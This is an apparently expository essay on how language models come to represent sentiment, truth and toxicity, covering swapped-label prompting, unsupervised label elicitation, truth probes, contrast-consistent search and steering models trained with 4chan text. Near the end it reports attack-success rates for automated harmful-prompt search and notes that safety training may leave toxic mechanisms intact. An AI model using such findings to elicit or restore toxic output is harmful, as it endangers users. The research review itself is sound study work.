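Examples seem to help most when a label's meaning is a matter of convention. *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025) found that models given no examples classified positive and negative statements about companies well but usually got neutral ones wrong. A few examples corrected many of these errors, and adding more made little difference. A model can clearly distinguish good news from bad without having learned how mild a statement must be to be labeled neutral in a particular dataset.

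Prompting works for other tasks too if the model is large enough. Burns and colleagues compared it with finetuning on seven tasks, none of them about sentiment. Prompts with five correctly labelled examples did poorly with most model sizes but were competitive with finetuning for the largest models. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles something in the training text.

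### Swapped labels

If a model labels reviews correctly after a few examples, it may have learned from the examples or just relied on the usual meaning of labels like "positive". Swapping the labels in the examples distinguishes these explanations. A model that follows the examples should label favourable reviews "negative", while one that relies on the usual meanings should still label them "positive".

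Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 examples per class and averaging the results over six tasks, two of them about sentiment. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that had learned the swapped labels would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. The largest PaLM model's accuracy fell to 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about 50%.

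A score of 22.5% is better evidence that a model has learned the concepts than a score of 50% would be. To give the wrong answer so consistently, a model must be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and separate the concept from the word that usually stands for it.

A related test replaces "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the examples are the only clue to the task. Larger models lost little accuracy, while smaller ones lost much more. On SST, however, even with few examples, small models did better than chance. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, and only the one with 540 billion did well. Judged by how few labeled examples the models need, sentiment is more salient than logical entailment.

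Instruction tuning had opposite effects in the two tests. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", but its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were swapped. Training on ordinary instructions seems to tie a concept more tightly to its usual name, so the concept becomes easier to elicit with that name but harder to elicit with a different one.

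Krishna Kumar concludes from his tests that small models can't learn swapped labels from a prompt. His evidence is weaker than he suggests. With one swapped example, accuracy on sentiment fell by only 5 to 10 points, but with eight it fell by more than 40, and he didn't test whether it would keep falling with more examples. His prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, which contradicts the swapped examples. Wei and colleagues' prompts contained only inputs and outputs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model did learn swapped labels for financial sentiment, though it needed far more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

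The wording of the prompt also matters. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that some instructions made models better at following swapped labels, including for financial news. Finetuning can also succeed where prompting fails. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested swapped labels on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting did very badly, and finetuning did much better.

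*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers one explanation for the effect of size. In its theoretical model, small models concentrate on the most important features of a task, while large ones also cover less important features. Large models are therefore more easily affected by unusual examples, including mislabeled ones. This means the ability to follow swapped labels has a drawback, because a model that readily adopts a new meaning for "negative" will also adopt an annotator's mistakes.

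### Elicitation without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to do without labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset itself. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of inconsistencies).

Each term in the sum measures how well the model can predict one label from the rest. If all the labels express a single concept that the model represents, each should be easy to predict. The second part counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two parts, and Wen and colleagues start with a value of 50.

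In an invented example, a dataset contains four claims. One is that a kettle review is more favourable than a toaster review, and another is the reverse. The other two compare a lamp review with a fan review in the same way.

| Way of labelling the claims | Probability of each label, given the rest | Prediction part | Inconsistencies | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sentiment | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
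| By which review is longer | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| At random, but consistently | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All "true" | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

Labelling by sentiment scores higher than labelling by length because the model can continue the sentiment pattern more easily. But labelling everything "true" scores higher than both, even though the formula penalizes it for two contradictory pairs and counts each pair twice. So whenever two labels conflict, ICM also tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.

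The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step the model labels one example, using all the other labeled examples as a prompt, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions. The algorithm keeps the change if U rises. It also keeps some changes that lower U, to help it escape from a bad start, but does so less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then finetune the model on the finished labels.

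They compared this with finetuning on other labels, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the next two:

| Task | True or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a common misconception true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
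| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the third task, ICM did better than training on labels from individual human annotators (first column). People who tried the fourth task were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor supervision.

In another test, ICM's labels worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors do less harm than a weak supervisor's errors. A possible explanation is that a weak supervisor's mistakes can teach the student a different rule, while ICM's mistakes are consistent with the student's own version of the concept. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

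Some of the test questions may have been in Llama's pretraining text. Wen and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models scored close to chance on most of the tasks when given no examples. They also trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons not in its pretraining text. On average, an assistant trained with that reward model scored as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code, though the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models.

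For Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. Human labels were still valuable where the model's own judgement was poor. On two hard test sets, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were near chance.

ICM uses no labels for the task, but people still supervise it by naming the concept in the prompt, for instance by asking whether a claim is true, and by choosing the rules for consistency. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods like ICM as semi-supervised if pretraining counts as part of training. It also connects coherence with description length, the number of bits needed to specify a set of labels to someone who has the pretrained model. The most coherent labels have the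 shortest description. This length is the log₂(1/p) from the start of this section, so ICM in effect chooses the labelling that was most probable before anyone supplied a label.

### When the intended concept isn't the most salient one

ICM should therefore fail when the intended concept has a low p, and Wen and colleagues built a case to show this. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, and generated pairs in which one poem did and the other didn't. They asked Llama 70B only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

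The model could surely detect the word "sun", but nothing led it to connect the word with a better poem. Wen and colleagues say that the concept isn't salient to the model, though salience in this sense also depends on the prompt. An instruction to prefer poems about the sun would have made the task trivial, and a handful of labelled pairs would probably have been enough too.

A less artificial problem arises when the data contain another concept that is more salient than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on such data. They included a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model's labels from one round serve as examples in the next, but not ICM itself. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods'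 labels matched the comments' toxicity at least about as well as their explicitness, though the ICM-like method was an exception. Nearly every method, including that one, failed to pick out factually correct statements by politicians and sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

Canavan and colleagues also added distracting features to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the character's opinion is the most salient of the three features. But they infer this from the drop in accuracy, so the result can't also confirm that salience caused the drop. A separate measure of salience, such as the number of labels needed to learn each feature,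 would make the explanation testable. They name sentiment as another feature that might be more salient than the intended concept, but their main experiments don't include it.

Supervision from an easier task sometimes helps. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank computer commands as safe or malicious. With Llama 70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

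Labelling a few examples for the task itself should often be the easier remedy. If a model could be using either toxicity or explicitness, labelling most comments won't help tell which, because comments that are both or neither fit both concepts equally well. If the task is to detect explicitness, one correctly labelled comment that is explicit but friendly rules out toxicity. Ten comments chosen this way could help more than thousands chosen at random, provided someone knows which competing concept to look for and can label the deciding cases correctly.

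## Do truthfulness and harmfulness become salient in the same way?

Reviewers choose their own star ratings, so the ratings nearly always match their opinions. Truth has no comparable label. People don't mark the myths they repeat as false, and they rarely mark facts as true. Phrases like "it is a fact that" show what the writer believes, and people also use them for false claims. Fact-checking websites do print verdicts beside claims. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, mention these sites as a possible source of truth labels, but they expect the labels to cover few statements. Fact-checkers can also be wrong, and the claims they check usually appear on many other pages without the verdict.

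Harmful text sometimes has a label nearby, such as a reply that calls a post disgusting. Because the reply comes after the post, a model should predict it better if it has already worked out that the post is harmful. But replies to an abusive post may also applaud it, and a moderator's removal notice usually replaces the text it refers to, so the model sees the label without the text. Developers also filter toxic text out of the data before training, which *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as common practice.

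Web text therefore rarely labels statements explicitly as truthful or harmful. Representing sentiment helps a model predict a review because the reviewer's opinion affects many of its words. Representing truth could help in the same way, but only if a true statement makes the next one more likely to be true.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi and colleagues think that this condition holds because accurate writers have things in common. They start from Andreas's idea that a language model represents something about the writer of a text. A health agency and a newspaper write about different subjects, but both tend to write accurately and formally. A model can group such sources into what Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. When a text resembles the writing of this group, the model can predict true statements even on a subject that the text's writer hasn't mentioned before.

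A test for this used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on the activations at the end of a question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca began writing it. The probe's F1 score peaked at about 65%, which is above chance but modest. It may have detected something simpler than a persona, such as the false assumption that many of the questions contain.

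Joshi and colleagues then finetuned Alpaca on true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. These are the percentages of truthful answers:

| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
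| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The training questions had no factual connection with the test questions, so Alpaca can't have learned the test answers from them. A fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths, and 20 examples in a prompt were enough for a substantial improvement, so truthful answering looks fairly salient by the few-label measure.

In the last column, which covers the other set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points. With 83 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 10 points. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. Alpaca may have learned partly to contradict the question, which would help less on questions that someone else wrote. Training on false answers had a clear effect on both sets.

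### Agents that disagree about arithmetic

To find out whether personas depend on the training data, Joshi and colleagues made a synthetic dataset of arithmetic equations. Each operator is a symbol with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random as the true meaning. Every equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it. If the true meaning is addition, a truthful agent usually writes that 3 and 2 give 5, and an untruthful agent usually writes that they give 1.

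In one version of the data, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable in general. Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on each version. They then trained probes at the equals sign on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher when the data contained a group of truthful agents, and their scores varied widely when it didn't.

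In another experiment, four agents never appeared with one of the operators during training. When the data contained a truthful group, the model gave that operator's true meaning a high probability for the most truthful of the four agents and a low probability for the least truthful. Without a truthful group, the model mostly predicted that the most truthful agent would be wrong, because the agent most similar to it was wrong about that operator.

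The model trained with personas seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. At the equals sign, linear probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, whichever agent's name came first. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation stayed below 50%. If large language models work the same way, finetuning only needs to change which answer the model picks, which would explain why a few examples have such a large effect.

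However, "true" is only a label in this experiment. Joshi and colleagues assigned the true meanings at random, so swapping "true" and "false" throughout would have given the same results. The model learned which agents belong to each of two camps, but had no way to learn which camp was right. On the web, the more accurate camp may also write more formally or cite more sources, and a model could tell the camps apart by those signs alone. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define the persona in real models, or whether those features are spurious.

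### Learning the facts first and truth later

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed all such signs. They propose the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Each of their training texts has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are correct in a proportion ρ of the texts and random in the rest. The style is the same in both cases, so a model can detect a false text only if it knows the facts.

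A model that knows the facts and detects which kind of text it is processing saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute, compared with one that knows the facts but ignores the kind of text, provided that there are very many possible attributes. That is one bit if half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. By the argument about small savings, a model should learn the facts quickly and the distinction between true and false texts much later.

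Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects with 99% true texts. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with almost complete certainty even after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement, so it was apparently using the distinction. With 99.9% true texts the change happened later, and with only true texts it didn't happen.

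The mechanism is simple enough to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that the vector at the second subject always has a component of 1 on some fixed axis. The attention head adds contributions from the first subject and its attribute. "France" contributes −1 on an axis for France and "Paris" +1 on the same axis, so they cancel. "Rome" contributes +1 on an axis for Italy instead, so after "France, Rome" nothing cancels:

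| First two tokens | Fixed axis | France axis | Italy axis | Length | Fixed axis after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France, Rome | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Italy, Paris | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |

Before normalisation, no linear boundary can separate the true text from the two false ones, because the true vector is the average of the two false vectors. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. The false vectors are longer, so they shrink more, and a threshold of 0.8 on the fixed axis identifies the true text. The other components of the true vector also become relatively larger, including those that predict the next attribute, so the model predicts it more confidently. Probes of the trained network likewise worked well only after normalisation. Before it, they did no better than always guessing the most common class.

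Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small transformers trained on pairs of real sentences that were either both true or both false. They also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned the correct answer less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Adding the average difference between true and false activations in a middle layer tended to raise that probability, even though the false sentences remained in the prompt.

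The evidence that falsehoods cluster in web text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators judged how factual each mentioned event was. About 2.1% of the mentions they kept were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels appear to record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would then count as "false", so the figures are little help in judging whether false claims cluster.

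Another limit is that, in this world, the true attribute is defined as the one that most often follows the subject. If most texts repeat a misconception, a model that works this way will treat the misconception as true and the correction as false.

### Does one direction separate true statements from false ones?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models have a direction for truth that doesn't depend on the topic. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, half of them false, and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop, where models also store a summary of a sentence's sentiment.

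In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. This suggests that what the probes learned was not specific to numbers. Generalisation was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model.

A truth probe might instead detect text to which the model assigns high probability. To check this, Marks and Tegmark included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements in sets like this one, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability.

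They also added a probe's direction to the model's representations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and then asked the model whether each statement was true. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled the statements as confidently as if their truth had changed. The directions came from statements about cities, including negated ones, and were tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a logistic-regression direction scored 0.33 for making false statements seem true, and the direction from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.85. As with sentiment, a probe that classifies well doesn't necessarily find the direction with the most influence on the output. A direction based only on probable and improbable text scored 0.70 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark can't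 explain this result, which weakens the claim that the intervention acts on truth in particular.

Later tests show that the direction depends on both the layer and the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards, but that between layers 4 and 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0. The probes therefore ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some layers represent whether two things are closely associated, which may explain the failure on negation, since "Paris" and "France" are associated with or without a "not" between them. The mechanism in Ravfogel and colleagues' network also detects a match between a subject and its usual attribute,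 so it would need a further step to handle negation.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the more sceptical conclusion that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. Probes did transfer within groups of similar tasks, such as three sets of factual questions, but specialised domains had their own directions.

The positive and negative results are compatible if a model has a fairly general direction for whether a simple statement matches known facts, and other directions for whether an answer is correct in a subject like biology. But users who want to know whether a model's answer is true will often ask about something outside the probe's training data, where these probes are least reliable. Marks and Tegmark also used only uncontroversial statements, so their results can't distinguish truth from common belief.

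### Searching for truth without labels

All of these probes need statements already labeled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no such labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. For a review, one version ends by saying that the sentiment is positive and the other that it is negative. The researchers record the model's activations for both. From each "positive" vector they subtract the average of all the "positive" vectors, and they do the same for the "negative" ones. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be which word comes last. Then they fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability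 of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. By itself it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
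| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is the same if the probe labels every true statement false and every false one true, so Burns and colleagues report whichever labeling is more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the prompt, the answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 80%. This is the result one would hope for from a method that reads a model's representations rather than its output.

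Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is a salient feature because CCS sometimes works with a single unlabelled pair, and because using the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most is nearly as accurate (70.1%). However, four of the ten datasets are about sentiment or topic. The "true" version of a pair in those datasets names the right sentiment or topic, so the results partly reflect the salience of these concepts. But probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately, which is evidence for a more general direction.

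### Knowledge or whatever is most prominent?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that nothing in CCS is specific to truth. They prove that a probe that tracks any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every review that mentions a kettle, and the reverse for every other review. Its loss would be zero because its answers are perfectly consistent and confident. They also prove that any CCS probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any other way and has the same loss.

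These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can use the kettle only if the model's activations already combine the kettle with the last word of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice by fitting each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

The main results of the first two experiments are for IMDB film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels classified the reviews well. Then the researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods now sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

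In a more realistic version of the test, each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. All the methods without labels now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment, though supervised probes could still decode it well. Methods without labels can therefore miss even a concept as salient as sentiment when another is more prominent in a particular set of prompts.

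The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was the best guide to what would come next in the text. The probes may not have detected her opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match.

The topic experiment used DBpedia, whose short texts fall into 14 categories, and drew half of the data from texts about companies. In the prompt, Alice named topics correctly except for companies, which she always mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's pattern, getting the company texts wrong while doing fairly well on the others. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. The simpler methods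 mostly kept naming the correct topic, so an opinion the model has to infer seems to distract less than one stated in the prompt.

Small changes in wording also mattered. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla improved when the prompt said to interpret questions literally, although this instruction doesn't change which answers are true. CCS and the simplest alternative also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would imply. This suggests that the logical consistency in the loss contributes little, and that both methods work mostly by comparing two versions of the same text.

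Burns had already argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues report that he also expects only a few features to behave like truth, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. They disagree, because a model that predicts web text benefits from representing what many groups believe, and each group's beliefs are roughly consistent. Joshi and colleagues' agents, for example, gave false answers that were as coherent as the true ones.

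In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky et al. (2023) improved CCS's poor performance on models that predict the next token. They also used conjunctions to decide which side of the probe means "true", since "A and B" is true only when both parts are. That makes CCS fully unsupervised, but a consistent set of false beliefs can also obey the rules for "and". Labeling a few questions where the truth and the alternatives give different answers would be more direct, as it was for toxic and explicit comments, but people can only label questions they can answer.

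### Adding toxic text to the training data

Li and colleagues studied harm by varying the training data directly. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice. They treated C4 as clean and 4chan as toxic, so nobody labelled individual posts.

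A toxic post makes further toxic text more likely, so recognising toxicity helps a model predict what comes next, and it helps more often when more of the training text comes from 4chan. The models got steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each attention head, using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen that people had marked as toxic or not. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher (0.7 to 1.2) with 25% 4chan text than with none. The increase is small, but the number of heads with especially high accuracy also grew, and those are the heads that matter for steering. Since ToxiGen's texts are machine-generated, the probes can't have succeeded just by recognising 4chan's style.

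Li and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which may force rare concepts to share directions with common ones. They define a concept's entanglement as its highest absolute cosine similarity with any other concept. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature's entanglement fell sharply as its share of the training data grew. They did not measure entanglement this way in OLMo. Their claim that toxicity became less entangled there is based on the better probes and on how well steering worked.

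The steering method shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. These are the results for models without 4chan text and with 10% of it. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from an automatic rater, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text:

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
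| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model when neither was treated, but less toxic whenever both received the same treatment. Its lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with serious damage to its general predictions, so weak steering is the more useful case. Weak steering reduced its toxicity to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the model without 4chan text still scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

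With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text. Li and colleagues warn that the best share will differ for other models. The models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total and on more informal conversation, which C4 may contain less of. Replacing the 4chan text with harmless forum posts would help show how much of the benefit comes from the toxicity itself.

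The study also compares two earlier methods by Prabhumoye and colleagues, which add a printed label to each training text giving its toxicity, either as a score or in a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." At test time, the user starts with the label for harmless text. On ToxiGen prompts, this reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0, well below the unlabelled model's 32.1 with a polite request. On another set of prompts, the labelled models scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the untreated model's 31.2. Printed labels can evidently give users a way to ask for harmless text, but how well they work depends on the prompt.

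### Representing harm and avoiding it

The same training text made the OLMo models better at recognising toxicity and more likely to produce it. Next-token prediction doesn't discourage toxic text, and a model that represents toxicity well can continue a toxic thread more accurately, just as the 2017 network could write complaints as well as praise. The preference for harmless text came from the treatments, which researchers chose for that purpose. The opposite treatments should make the model more toxic. Truth is similar, since finetuning Alpaca on false answers changed its behaviour as readily as finetuning it on true ones.

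Removing a concept from the training text is therefore a crude way to make a model avoid it. Li and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering out toxic text made models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. A model that can't recognise abuse is no use for moderating a forum, and it is harder to steer away from subtler kinds of abuse. But a model that represents toxicity well is riskier if someone releases it without further treatment or later undoes that treatment. Li and colleagues mention evidence that alignment training tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text, leaving them in place.

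They also tested resistance to attacks, using an algorithm that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 10%. Steering clearly helped, but the difference between the two models is less certain, because with 200 attack prompts a gap of 7.5 points could easily be due to chance.

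Toxicity is also only one kind of harm, and it shows in the wording. Polite, accurate instructions for making a poison contain no abuse, so a toxicity probe probably wouldn't respond to them. Whether they cause harm depends on what a reader does afterwards, which the web page rarely records.
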